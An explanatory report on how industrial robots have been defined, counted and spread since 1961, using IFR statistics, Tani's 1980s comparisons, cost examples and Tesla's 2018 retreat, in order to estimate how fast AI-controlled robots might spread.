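# The spread of industrial robots since 1961 and what it implies for the speed of physical automation

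## What an industrial robot is and how robots are counted

Industrial robots are programmable mechanical arms that weld, paint, lift and assemble things, mostly in factories. The first one started work in 1961. By the end of 2025 about five million were in operation, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. How that number grew, and what slowed it, is relevant to how fast robots controlled by modern AI can spread, because somebody still has to build, pay for and install each one.

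A base rate is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases, used as the starting point of a forecast. The reference class is the set of cases the forecaster treats as comparable. A diffusion curve shows how the use of a technology changes over time. It is often S-shaped, with use growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

Six decades of factory robots seem an obvious reference class for AI-controlled machines, and any base rate drawn from them depends on how accurately the robots were counted. Most of the counts come from a single organisation, and the most quoted figure, the number of robots in use, is calculated rather than counted directly.

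### The definition

The IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition. The 2021 edition of the standard ISO 8373 defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". The robot can be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and it must be used for automation in an industrial environment.

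Almost every term in this definition excludes some machines. IFR's *Industrial robots* defines a manipulator as a set of segments that turn or slide relative to one another. An axis is one direction of motion, straight or rotary, so a device that only pushes parts back and forth along a line has too few axes to qualify. "Reprogrammable" means the user can change the motions without changing the mechanism. "Multipurpose" means the user can adapt the machine to a different job, if necessary by altering the mechanism. Automatic control means the machine follows a stored task program, so an arm that an operator steers by joystick is only a "robotic device". *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearly statistical report, excludes such devices from its count (Müller, 2025).

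Much factory automation falls outside this definition. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, a survey of the IFR's data, give the examples of elevators, conveyors and weaving machines, which can't be reprogrammed for other tasks, need a human operator, or both. The IFR also excludes machines that serve a single piece of equipment and are controlled by it, such as loaders for machine tools, assembly equipment for circuit boards and automated storage systems. A manufacturer could install all of these without adding to the robot count, so Jurkat and colleagues treat the count only as a proxy for automation in general.

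Some of the classifications are odd. Machines that move silicon wafers around a chip factory count as industrial robots because they have their own control systems, but machines that pick and place integrated circuits do not count. An industrial arm that mixes drinks in a bar is counted twice, as an industrial robot and as a service robot, the trade's term for robots used outside industrial automation.

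For comparisons with newer machines, the most important exclusion from the industrial robot count is the autonomous mobile robot (AMR), a wheeled machine that carries goods and finds its own way. It usually has neither three axes nor any means of handling objects, so the IFR classes it as a service robot even when it works in a factory. If the owner mounts an arm on it, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. The IFR has started a separate survey for humanoid robots and asked suppliers for their 2025 figures. A boom in warehouse carriers or humanoids could therefore have little effect on the industrial robot count.

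### Who counts the robots

The international count began in 1973, when the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) started to collect and process robot statistics. UNECE worked with the IFR from the federation's founding in 1987, and responsibility passed to the IFR's own statistical department from 2003. That department first compiled the full statistics in 2005, though the UN still published them, and the IFR has done both since 2006. The department is in Frankfurt at the VDMA, the association of German machinery makers. This history comes from Jurkat and colleagues, one of whom also had a post at the VDMA, so they saw the process closely but may have viewed it favorably.

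The data come from what robot makers report. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022), in the journal version of their survey, contrast these voluntary contributions with an official statistical database. The IFR's constitution does oblige member companies to report, but no law obliges a company to join, and non-members report only if they choose to. National associations fill some of the gaps, though the Chinese association, for legal reasons, can pass on only its members' figures. Even so, Jurkat and colleagues repeat an estimate that the data cover more than 90% of the world market.

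Each supplier fills in two questionnaires, one that splits its installations by country and application and another that splits them by country and customer industry. The statisticians check that the totals agree and then compare them with the national associations' numbers, so the totals are the most reliable part of the data. The finer divisions are less reliable, partly because suppliers often do not know where a robot ended up and partly because of a confidentiality rule. Starting with the figures for 2014, the IFR has published a number for a country's industry only if it is based on reports from at least four companies, and otherwise it counts the robots as "unspecified". Jurkat and colleagues found that, on average across countries from 1993 to 2019, 45% of the robot stock had no assigned industry and 28% had no assigned application. Those averages are high largely because of small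 markets, and the unassigned share has dropped sharply since 2005. A world total for 2015 can therefore be used with some confidence, but the number of robots in a small country's food industry in 1998 probably cannot.

Changes in coverage can also look like changes in the number of robots. Before 2004, the North American figures covered only members of the region's trade association, so some of the apparent growth between earlier and later years may be due to better reporting.

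Japan's figures have the opposite problem, and it matters more because Japan had far more robots than any other country in the 1980s. Its industry association used six classes of industrial robot. The two simplest were manual manipulators, which a person operates directly, and fixed-sequence robots, which repeat a set series of motions. Other countries called both of these automatic machines. Neither meets the ISO definition, because a manual manipulator is not automatically controlled and a fixed-sequence robot is not reprogrammable. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987), a working paper from a research institute in Austria, excludes both classes from the Japanese data and fixed-sequence robots from the Italian data. Tani had judged an earlier attempt at the same correction insufficient. Japan still led on his adjusted figures, with 93,000 robots in 1985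 compared with 20,000 in the United States.

Joining the unadjusted Japanese numbers to a later series inflates the starting count and so understates growth. The problem continues after the 1980s. Müller warns of a break in the Japanese series between 2000 and 2001, when definitions and coverage came into line with international practice. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) still published its national results for 2024 under the joint heading "manipulators and robots", with surface-mount technology (the placing of components on circuit boards) among the applications. The IFR excludes dedicated machines of that kind.

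### From shipments to a stock

The IFR aims to count annual installations, the robots put to work at customers' sites in a given year. Many suppliers know only when a robot left their own warehouse, so the IFR accepts shipment figures from them instead. Many robots go first to a system integrator, a firm that builds the robot into a complete working installation for the final user, and integrators often export what they build. A robot shipped to a German integrator may end up welding in Poland but be counted in Germany. It may also spend months in transit, in a storeroom or half-assembled on the integrator's floor, and so be counted a year before it does any work. Müller considers shipment data a good substitute when the maker sells directly to the user but error-prone when an integrator is involved. A lag of some months hardly matters over decades, but it could matter a good deal in a single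 boom year, when integrators may be stocking up.

Installations count the robots added during a year, while the operational stock is the number in use at the end of it. The IFR has no data on how many old robots have stopped working, so it has to estimate the stock. It uses a figure from JARA for Japan and assumes that every robot elsewhere works for exactly 12 years and is then retired. The estimate for each of those other countries is therefore the sum of its latest 12 years of installations. Economists call the assumption that a machine works fully until it is retired "one-hoss shay" depreciation, after the carriage in a comic poem that ran perfectly until the day it fell to pieces.

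Suppose a country buys its first 100 robots in year 1 and another 100 each year after. At the end of year 12 its stock is 1,200. In year 13 it adds 100 robots and the 100 from year 1 drop out of the count, so the stock stays at 1,200 for as long as purchases hold steady. Installations therefore include replacements, and can stay high while the number of robots at work does not grow.

The usual alternative removes a constant share of the stock every year. If this share, the depreciation rate, is *d*, this year's stock is this year's installations plus (1 − *d*) times last year's stock. At 10%, the same country has 100 robots after one year, 190 after two and 271 after three. Jurkat and colleagues recomputed the world stock in this way at 5, 10 and 15%. The table below compares the methods for the imaginary country, and its last column covers a market where purchases have long grown by 10%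 a year.

| Method | 100 robots a year: stock after 12 years | 100 robots a year: stock in the long run | Purchases growing 10% a year: stock per 100 robots bought in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-year rule | 1,200 | 1,200 | 750 |
| 5% depreciation | 919 | 2,000 | 733 |
| 10% depreciation | 718 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 15% depreciation | 572 | 667 | 440 |

In a steady market the 12-year rule retires one robot in twelve each year, or 8.3% of the stock. In a growing market it retires a smaller share because most of the robots are young, and with 10% growth the stock is close to what 5% depreciation would give. This fits the real data, in which Jurkat and colleagues found that the IFR's stocks imply average depreciation of 4 to 7% a year between 1993 and 2019. Many economists who rebuild the stock for their own studies assume 10% depreciation, which in a market growing like the one in the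 last column would give about a quarter fewer robots than the IFR's method from the same sales.

The evidence for a 12-year working life is thin. A pilot study that the UNECE and the IFR ran with major robot makers in 2000 suggested a life closer to 15 years. Tax rules assume shorter lives. German schedules write a robot off over five years in the car industry and six in mechanical engineering, and American tax law also uses five. Müller reasonably discounts these, since owners can refurbish a robot and keep it running long after it has been written off. Müller also expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five years, which is harder to dismiss. In the growing market shown in the table, the stock would be about 12% above the IFR's figure if robots lasted 15 years, and 44% below it if they lasted five. The IFR conceded in its 2020 edition that the differences were substantial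 and needed further investigation, but it has kept the 12-year rule.

The choice of method matters little for a base rate when purchases grow at a steady pace, because every method in the table then produces a stock that grows at that same pace. Only the level of the stock differs. When the growth of purchases changes, the methods give different growth rates for the stock. For instance, a burst of buying produces a burst of retirements exactly 12 years later in the IFR's stock, whether or not the machines have been scrapped.

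### Robot density, and what a count of units hides

Larger countries tend to have more robots because of their size, so comparisons between countries usually use robot density, the operational stock per 10,000 people employed, most often in manufacturing. Ranking countries by density instead of total stock can reverse their order. Tani's adjusted figures for 1980 show 14,250 robots in Japan and 795 in Sweden, but Sweden had slightly more per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 13.1 against Japan's 12.6 (converted from Tani's rates per thousand employees). Tani cautioned that one big company's purchases can raise the national figure in a country of Sweden's size.

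Density also depends on the number of workers. British manufacturing employment fell from 7.9 million in 1974 to 5.5 million in 1985, which would have raised the country's robot density by 43% with no change in the number of robots. Employment figures also arrive late, so the IFR often uses preliminary figures and revises the density later, as it did for China.

Stock and density both count every robot as one, whether it is a giant arm that lifts car bodies or a tabletop arm that sorts small parts. Tani accepted this because the alternative, adding up the robots' money value, would have produced a series that was harder to compare, given unstable exchange rates and falling prices for the same type of machine. But unit counts are a poor measure of how much physical work machines have taken over. In its main survey, the IFR asks suppliers about a robot's type, country, application and customer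 industry, but about load capacity only for the German market. The published breakdowns do not cover speed, the hours a robot runs or the number of different tasks it performs, and a maker would seldom know the last two.

These gaps distort the growth trend in different directions. Jurkat and colleagues note that many robots sold in recent years are small, which also lowers the average price. A shift towards small arms would make the number of robots grow faster than their total lifting capacity. Faster machines and longer shifts would make the number grow more slowly than the work done. A robot that runs around the clock can work three times the hours of one that runs a single shift, but each counts as one of the five million.

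## Growth of the world's robot stock since 1961

The world's stock of industrial robots has grown at very uneven rates. It doubled about every two years between 1974 and 1984. Between 1993 and 2004 it grew by about 3% a year, a rate that would double it in 23 years. In 2025 it grew by 9%, which would double it in eight years if sustained.

### The first Unimates

The American inventor George Devol applied in 1954 for a patent on a machine that could record a series of movements and replay them. Joseph Engelberger met Devol at a cocktail party two years later and founded a company, Unimation, to build it, as Kodaira (2024) recounts in *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots*, a history for Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science. General Motors (GM) put the first Unimate to work in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey, handling red-hot die-cast parts such as door handles. It ran nearly around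 the clock for more than ten years, according to Weber (2011), in *Happy 'Big 5-0' Robot!*

The robot cost Unimation $65,000 to make and sold for $18,000, according to IFR's *Robot History*. Weber gives a price of $25,000 and development costs of $5 million. Full-scale production began only in 1966, and the company first made a profit in 1975, according to History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*. Engelberger later recalled that technical problems remained after 1961 and that many executives still thought of robots as science fiction.

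The machine was also crude by current standards. A Unimate of the late 1960s weighed 1,600 kg and moved an 11 kg load at 0.75 metres a second, to within 1.27 mm of its target. Kodaira compares it with a current robot for a 10 kg load, which weighs about 100 kg, reaches 10 metres a second and repeats its position to within 0.02 mm.

GM's new plant at Lordstown, Ohio, was the first large test. Kodaira counts 26 Unimates on its spot-welding line in 1970, while Weber writes that GM ordered 66 for the plant. The IFR credits the robots with raising the automated share of body welding above 90%, compared with 20 to 40% at traditional plants. Kodaira reports that hourly output rose, but that the robots broke down often and the benefits fell short of GM's hopes.

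The United States had about 200 robots in April 1970, according to an estimate by Engelberger that Ayres and Miller (1981) reproduce in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*. Growing from one robot to 200 in nine years means growth of 80% a year, or a doubling every 14 months, but this rate is not very informative because the starting point is a single machine. American factories added an average of about 22 robots a year over that period. The US count reached 1,200 by the end of 1974, growing 47% a year and doubling every 1.8 years.

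### Electric drives and Japan's take-off

Japanese manufacturers were interested in robots early. When Engelberger lectured in Japan in 1966, 700 people came and asked questions for more than two hours. Similar talks in the United States had drawn fewer than ten people. Kawasaki licensed the Unimate in 1968 and built the first Japanese industrial robot a year later.

The Unimate ran on hydraulic pressure and replayed joint angles stored on a magnetic drum, which required almost no calculation. A programmable robot stores positions in three-dimensional coordinates, and its controller has to calculate every few milliseconds which joint angles will put the tool in the right place. This became practical as processors got cheaper. The German firm KUKA built a robot with six electrically driven axes in 1973. A year later, the Swedish firm ASEA introduced a microprocessor-controlled robot, and the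 American toolmaker Cincinnati Milacron introduced one controlled by a minicomputer.

Kodaira, who worked on robots at Mitsubishi Electric from 1978, thinks these advances led dozens of Japanese firms to start developing robots. Demand came from car and electronics makers. After the 1973 oil crisis, Japanese manufacturers became more concerned with efficiency than expansion, and in the 1980s they invested heavily without hiring many more workers. Early robots did not meet these customers' requirements, but the customers wanted automation enough to make the robots work, and kept sending the robot makers new specifications. Japanese unions, most of them organised by company rather than by trade, generally supported automation.

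In the adjusted counts compiled by Tani, Japan's robot stock grew by 56% a year from 1974 to 1980 and by 46% a year from 1980 to 1985. The growth rate did not jump in 1980, which the Japan Robot Association calls the first year of the robot's diffusion, but the number of robots added each year rose from about 5,000 in 1980 to nearly 26,000 in 1985. New electronics cannot explain all of the early growth, since very few of the robots installed worldwide were computer-controlled when Ayres and Miller wrote in 1981.

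### Tani's comparison of eight countries

Tani collected figures for Japan, the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and Sweden, which together had more than 90% of the robots in the OECD group of rich countries. Their combined stock grew from about 2,600 robots in 1974 (with no figure for Belgium) to about 99,000 in 1984. It grew by an average of 44% a year, doubling about every 1.9 years.

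On a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, the robot densities of the six larger countries seemed to rise in parallel. Tani therefore fitted a single equation to all six:

log₁₀(density) = A + b + a × (year − 1980)

Here *A* sets Japan's level in 1980, *b* is each country's gap from Japan (zero for Japan), and *a* is the growth rate they all share. The estimate for *a* was 0.1675, which means density grew by 47% a year, since 10 to the power 0.1675 is 1.47. Dividing a country's gap by *a* gives its lag in years. For the United States *b* was −0.7285, so American density was about a fifth of Japan's, or 4.3 years behind at the common growth rate. The lag was 4.9 years for West Germany, 5.8 for Italy, 6.3 for France and 7.5 for Britain.

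The equation accounts for 96% of the variation in the data, but it assumes equal growth rates instead of testing for them, so the fit supports a common path less strongly than it seems to. In Tani's own figures, density grew much more slowly in the United States than in the other countries in the late 1970s. From 1980 to 1984 density grew by 45% a year in Japan and the United States, 51 to 59% in France, West Germany and Italy, and 73% in Britain, so the European lags were shrinking.

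Tani thought the lags could help predict how robots would spread in the other countries. Japan had 75 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 1985, and the lags implied that Germany would reach that density around 1990 and Italy around 1991. In 1993 Germany still had only 62 and Italy 70, according to figures from the UNECE and the IFR. The countries seem to have followed a common path only while they all had very few robots. Tani had already received reports of a slowdown in some countries in 1986, and the American market slumped after 1985.

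To explain the gaps between countries, Tani compared robot density with hourly wages in 1984. Tani reasoned that robots traded internationally at similar prices, so they should save more money where labor was expensive. Wages explained only 19% of the variation in density across all eight countries, but 81% when the United States was excluded. Among the remaining seven, a country with 10% higher wages had about 57% more robots per worker.

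Leaving out the United States removed a large exception. It had the highest wages of the eight countries, $9.19 an hour against Japan's $6.82, but less than a seventh of Japan's robot density. Tani suggested that the strong dollar had inflated American wages in the comparison, and calculated that the country would fit the pattern at 124 yen to the dollar, close to the rate in 1987. But in 1984 American firms were buying at about 238 yen to the dollar, which made imported robots cheap relative to their wage bills. If wages drove adoption, that should have led them to buy more. The evidence linking wages to robots therefore comes from seven countries and doesn't explain robot use in the United States, where the technology began.

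### Japan's standstill and the slow years

The world's robot stock grew by 16 to 23% a year in the late 1980s and at the start of the 1990s, fast enough to double every three to five years. Then a recession hit the main robot-buying countries. Growth slowed to 8% in 1992 and 6% in 1993, when the stock reached 610,000 robots.

Japan accounted for most of the change. More than 60,000 of the 81,000 robots sold worldwide in 1990 went to Japanese factories, but by 1994 Japan was installing fewer than 30,000 a year, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000), a summary of the UNECE's yearly survey. Most of the new robots replaced old machines, and in 1998 Japan retired more robots than it installed. Its stock peaked at 413,000 in 1997 and fell to 361,000 by the end of 2001, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003), the summary of a later survey.

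Japanese sales fell by nearly 40% in 2001. Some of this may be because Japan's figures stopped including machines built for a single task after 2000, according to *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17 per cent in 2004* (2006). But part of the fall was real, since Kodaira reports a steep drop in Japanese makers' shipments that year, using a definition that did not change.

Because Japan had more than half of the world's robots, the decline in its stock hid growth elsewhere. Between 1998 and 2001 the world stock grew by only 1.7% a year. Outside Japan it grew by more than 8% a year, from about 310,000 robots to 396,000.

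### The rise after 2010

The world market expanded quickly after 2010, with China as the main source of new demand. Guerry (2020), writing as head of the IFR in *President's Report*, said the stock increased by nearly 85% between 2014 and 2019. It stood at 2.7 million robots at the end of 2019 (IFR, 2020), which implies about 1.46 million in 2014. By 2023 it had reached 4,281,585, according to IFR survey data cited by The Robot Report.

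Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and 59% of them were in China. The United States installed almost 38,500, overtaking Japan, where installations fell by 19% to 36,219. The IFR puts the stock at the end of 2025 at 5 million, up 9%. Müller put the 2024 stock at 4,663,773, so the unrounded figure for 2025 is probably about 5.08 million.

The table puts the series together. The growth rates are averages since the row above, with doubling times in brackets.

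| End of year | Robots in use | Installed that year | Growth per year | Coverage and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 (April) | 200 | – | – | United States only; Ayres and Miller |
| **Break** | | | | From one country to several |
| 1974 | 2,600 | – | – | Seven countries, narrow definition; Tani |
| 1980 | 21,000 | – | 42% (2.0 years) | Same, plus Belgium; Tani |
| 1984 | 99,000 | – | 47% (1.8 years) | Same eight countries; Tani |
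| **Break** | | | | From eight countries to the world, with a wider definition in Japan |
| 1993 | 610,000 | 54,000 | – | World; IFR |
| 1998 | 720,000 | 71,000 | 3.4% (21 years) | World; *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* |
| 2001 | 757,000 | 78,000 | 1.7% (41 years) | World; *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* |
| **Break** | | | | Narrower definition for new Japanese robots from 2001 |
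| 2004 | 848,000 | 95,000 | 3.9% (18 years) | World; *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17 per cent in 2004* |
| 2014 | 1.46 million | – | 5.6% (13 years) | World, worked back from 2019; Guerry |
| 2019 | 2.7 million | 373,000 | 13% (5.6 years) | World; IFR |
| 2023 | 4.28 million | 541,000 | 12% (6 years) | World; The Robot Report |
| 2024 | 4.66 million | 542,000 | 8.9% (8 years) | World; Müller |
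| 2025 | 5.08 million | 600,000 | 9% (8 years) | World; IFR |

The change in Japan's definition probably makes growth between 2001 and 2014 look slower than it was. The stock for 2004 still included single-task machines that Japan had counted before 2001. These dropped out of the count over the following years, and new machines of the same kind were not added.

### What constant sales would lead to

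Factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024, but the world's stock rose by only 382,188 because the International Federation of Robotics dropped about 160,000 old robots from its count, which assumes that robots last 12 years.

That number will rise because sales grew so much in the 2010s. Sales fell 12% from 2018 to 2019, which implies that about 424,000 robots were sold in 2018. Those robots leave the count in 2030, so makers will have to sell about that many that year to keep the stock from shrinking, unless owners keep their machines longer than the rule assumes.

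The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations then stayed at 806,000 a year, the stock would keep growing until the end of 2040 and level off at 12 × 806,000, or about 9.7 million. If installations instead stayed at the 2025 level of 600,000 a year, the stock would level off at 7.2 million.

These ceilings depend on the assumed working life. At 806,000 installations a year, the stock would level off at 12.1 million if robots lasted 15 years and at 4 million, fewer than the IFR counts today, if they lasted five.

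For the robot stock to keep growing at a steady rate, annual installations must grow steadily too. The IFR's forecast implies that installations will rise by nearly 8% a year between 2025 and 2029. If they kept rising at that rate, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate and double about every nine years.

### One S-curve or several

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation, in which the growth rate equals *r* × (1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the current stock, *K* is the ceiling, and *r* is the growth rate when the stock is tiny. Under this formula, the growth rate can only fall as the stock approaches the ceiling. No single logistic curve can therefore describe the world's robot stock, whose growth rate fell from over 40% in the early 1980s to less than 2% around 2000, then climbed to 13% in the late 2010s.

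A logistic curve fitted in 1998 would have produced a bad forecast. Using the 44% annual growth of 1974 to 1984 as the starting rate and comparing it with 1998's 3% would have put the ceiling at a little under 800,000 robots. The stock reached 800,000 in 2003 and is now more than six times that.

Several national curves with different starting dates fit the record better. Japan's stock rose steeply until the early 1990s, and in 2024 it was only slightly above its 1997 peak, at 450,500, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). If Japan kept installing robots at the 2025 rate, and they lasted 12 years, its stock would settle at about 435,000. South Korea has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019, and its stock also seems close to levelling off. For all countries outside China combined, installations at the 2025 rate would support a stock of about 3 million, only 12%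 above the 2024 level. India is at a much earlier stage. Its installations have grown by 27% a year since 2020 but were still only about 10,500 in 2025.

It is less clear why Japan levelled off. A general technical limit is unlikely, although the UNECE's summary of its 2002 survey said that in the boom years it seemed as if "everything that could be robotized was robotized". By Müller's figures for 2024, South Korea has 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and Japan has 446, though the two countries have different industries, so Japan could not necessarily match Korea. Kodaira's explanation is economic. After Japan's asset bubble burst around 1990, manufacturers cut investment and moved production abroad. Overseas output rose from 8% of domestic output in 1990 to 16% in 2000, and the car and electronics firms that had bought most of the robots led the move. On this account, some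 of the growth Japan would otherwise have had took place in other countries.

National curves are easier to fit to past growth than to use in a forecast. They can fit almost any world total because each country has its own starting date, speed and ceiling, and the ceiling is hard to estimate until growth has slowed. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the IFR considers the Chinese market far from saturated and expects it to grow by an average of 5 to 10% a year through 2029. The IFR has reason to be optimistic because it is a trade body, and Japan's market looked unlimited to many people in 1990.

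The base rate depends greatly on whether we fit one curve or several to the growth in the robot stock. The stock grew by more than 40% a year when the leading industrial countries together had fewer than 100,000 robots. The 13% growth of the late 2010s depended heavily on one very large country adopting machines that others had used for decades, so it is a poor guide to how fast robots spread once most large manufacturing countries have them.

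## How a robot cell works and why it needs prepared surroundings

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer stored in advance. They need a structured environment, a workplace arranged so that parts, tools and people are where the robot's program requires them to be. Each new task means paying for that arrangement again, and this cost largely explains which jobs went to robots.

### Inside a spot-welding cell

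Spot welding joins overlapping metal sheets by squeezing them between two copper electrodes and passing a current through them. The robot arm that does this is one part of a robot cell, which also includes the tool, fixtures, feeders, sensors, controls and safety equipment. The robot maker ABB sells a standard cell for car body parts that has one arm with a welding gun, two fixture tables, an electrical cabinet, an operator's panel and a safety fence.

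The cycle begins when a worker or another machine places the sheets in a fixture, a frame whose pins and clamps hold them in one exact position. Sensors signal that the sheets are in and the clamps are closed. The arm carries the gun to the first stored position, the gun closes and welds, and the controller waits for a signal that the weld is finished before moving the arm on. After the last weld, the clamps open and the part goes to the next station. In a Volvo Trucks cell for underbody floors, after a programmed number of welds, the robot also takes its gun to a dressing tool that restores the worn copper tips, according to *Spot Welder End of Arm Tooling*, a training page.

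The basic way to program such a cell is called teaching. An engineer steers the arm to each position with a handheld control, stores that position, and adds instructions such as closing the gun. During playback, the controller moves the arm through the stored positions. Large car plants often prepare the program in a simulation first, then correct the positions on the real arm. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues at Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, write in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) that most robot handling in factories still depends on such fixed scripts, with little feedback from sensors.

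### Repeatability and accuracy

Teaching works because robot arms are much better at returning to a position than at reaching a calculated one. Repeatability is how closely an arm returns to the same commanded position over many visits from the same direction. It's the only positioning figure manufacturers print in their brochures, and it ranges from 0.01 to 0.1 mm, according to Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* (2014). Accuracy is how close the arm gets to a position specified in coordinates. Without calibration, an industrial robot is typically off by a few millimetres, according to *Bringing Accuracy to Industrial Robots*, an article from ÉTS, an engineering school in Quebec.

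The article gives the example of a robot that holds a mosquito and touches its stinger, about 0.02 mm wide, to the stinger of another mosquito. Once an engineer has taught it the position, the robot can do this thousands of times. But if the engineer then programs it to touch a third stinger exactly one metre from the second, it will miss by a wide margin, because the controller calculates with the dimensions of a perfect robot, while every real arm has slightly different segments and gears that flex. Teaching avoids the problem because the engineer judges the position by eye on the real arm, and the same errors recur each time the robot repeats the movement.

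To reduce these errors, engineers calibrate the arm by measuring it in about fifty poses and correcting the controller's model of it. A small calibrated robot can still be off by up to 0.5 mm. Calibration before delivery also doesn't establish the exact location of the fixture, which engineers often find hard to measure once the cell is in place.

Neither property helps if the part itself moves. If a sheet lies 3 mm to the left of its usual place, a robot with a repeatability of 0.02 mm will put every weld 3 mm from where it belongs. That may be tolerable on a wide flange, but not at the station that Kim and colleagues describe, where a cable has to enter a hole with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance. A part that bends is worse, because the controller can no longer work out the position of one end from the position of the other. A camera can measure the displacement, but reflections can cause errors.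 At Neuromeka, depth cameras gave unreliable readings for the cables, the holes and the shiny pads around them.

### How engineers remove the variation

The traditional solution is to change the surroundings so that the robot can stay simple. Fixtures hold a part in a set position, and feeders bring loose parts to a set position one after another. A vibrating feeder, for instance, shakes screws along a track so that they all arrive the same way up. Fixtures and feeders usually suit only one part or a small family of parts, so a new product often needs new ones.

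Compliant tools deal with the small errors that remain. A spring or a force sensor lets the tool give way on contact, and the controller can move a peg in a small spiral over a surface until the peg drops into the hole. Neuromeka's station uses a simpler version, in which the arm pulls the cable back by 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again if a sensor under the motor detects too much force.

Machine vision allows more variation in where parts lie. A camera measures how far a part has shifted or turned, and the controller adjusts the stored positions to match. This works well for rigid parts of known shape, because one measurement corrects every position. The fence keeps out people, who are the least predictable part of the workplace, although some newer arms limit their force so they can work without one.

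### Tasks that stayed hard

Fixtures and feeders are least useful for objects that change shape. In Neuromeka's motor factory, dedicated machines wound the coils and welded the stators, but a skilled worker still inserted and soldered the three power cables. A fixture can hold the motor, but a cable held at one end bends differently each time.

Cloth is limp and slippery. Too much force distorts it and too little lets it slide away, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Aitu, a Chinese sewing technology company, says its robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, but that figure is for one product category and one type of fabric.

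A robot test in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, because the same learned controller handled both kinds of task. It succeeded in 97 of 100 attempts to pick up and place objects, but in only 8 of 20 attempts to fit a bag into a bin. Two other controllers showed a similar gap. The runner-up on the bag task succeeded seven times, and 20 attempts are too few to rank the controllers, but they are enough to show that the bag task was much harder.

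Mixed bins are difficult for robots because every pick changes the pile. Objects hide one another, and the robot may grip two at once or push the one it needs into a corner. Putting each item in its own slot would solve this, but somebody would have to sort them first. Final car assembly combines many of these difficulties, because hoses, seals and cables go into tight spaces and differ between versions of the same car.

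### When a robot is cheaper than people or a dedicated machine

Preparing the surroundings is largely a fixed cost per task, so it pays only if the factory makes enough parts. A person needs little preparation but costs more per part. At the other extreme, a machine built for one operation is expensive to design but very fast.

Suppose a factory will make a part for five years, running two shifts or 4,000 hours a year:

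- A worker costs $30 an hour and handles 60 parts an hour, or 50 cents a part, with no preparation.
- A robot cell costs $200,000, also handles 60 parts an hour, and costs 10 cents a part for power, upkeep and loading.
- A dedicated machine costs $1 million, handles 600 parts an hour, and costs 2 cents a part to run.

The robot saves 40 cents a part, so it pays for itself after 200,000 / 0.40 = 500,000 parts, which takes about two years, or four years on a single shift. One cell can make at most 1.2 million parts in the five years, so a run of more than 3.6 million would need a fourth cell, at which point the dedicated machine becomes cheaper.

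| Parts made in five years | People | Robot cells | Dedicated machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50,000 | $210,000 | $1,002,000 |
| 1 million | $500,000 | $300,000 | $1,020,000 |
| 6 million | $3,000,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,120,000 |

These figures are invented, apart from the price of the cell, which is near the middle of the range in *Industrial Robot Integration*, a vendor's guide. They leave out interest, defects and resale value. The guide puts the arm and its controller at 30 to 40% of the installed cost. At 35%, the arm and controller would cost $70,000 here and everything else would cost $130,000.

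A free arm would therefore lower the break-even point only from 500,000 to 325,000 parts. Cutting the other costs to $30,000 while paying full price for the arm would lower it to 250,000, and each later task on the same arm would break even at only 75,000 parts. The main economic promise of robots that need less preparation is that they could make short runs worthwhile even if arms got no cheaper.

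### Tesla's retreat in 2018

Tesla tried to automate much more of its Model 3 production than was usual for a car, and in 2018 it partly reversed course. The company had planned to make 5,000 cars a week but was making closer to 2,000, according to Live Science. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that the excessive automation had been a mistake (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*). When asked, he agreed that robots had slowed production, and added that Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it didn't work (*Elon Musk drafts in humans after robots slow down Tesla Model 3*, Guardian).

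One of the failed machines, which Musk called the "flufferbot", was built to place fibreglass mats on battery packs. The task was simple for a person, but automating it took a complicated machine that did it badly, because the gripper could not handle the soft mats as flexibly as human fingers.

Robots in the car plant were not the only cause of the delay. Musk had also blamed battery module production at Tesla's factory in Nevada, according to Entrepreneur. Tesla's remedy there was more automation, a new line designed by a German engineering firm it had bought. But Tesla's managers said on an earnings call in May that less automation would raise profit margins, even though a letter to shareholders just before the call had described automation as central to the company's plans (Morris, 2018, *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated*).

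The month before Musk's admission, Warburton, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, had called Tesla's plan a fallacy. According to Business Standard, Warburton, who had earlier researched car assembly plants around the world for a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that automation in final assembly doesn't work and that Volkswagen and General Motors had already tried it and failed. Tesla was launching a new car in a hurry, so its failure alone would be weak evidence about robots. The earlier attempts by two experienced companies make it more likely that the tasks themselves were a large part of the problem.

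### What learned control had changed by 2026

AI-enabled robots learn to perceive and move largely from data instead of being programmed step by step. By 2026 they were working on some production lines and in warehouses, with results ranging from nearly perfect to disappointing.

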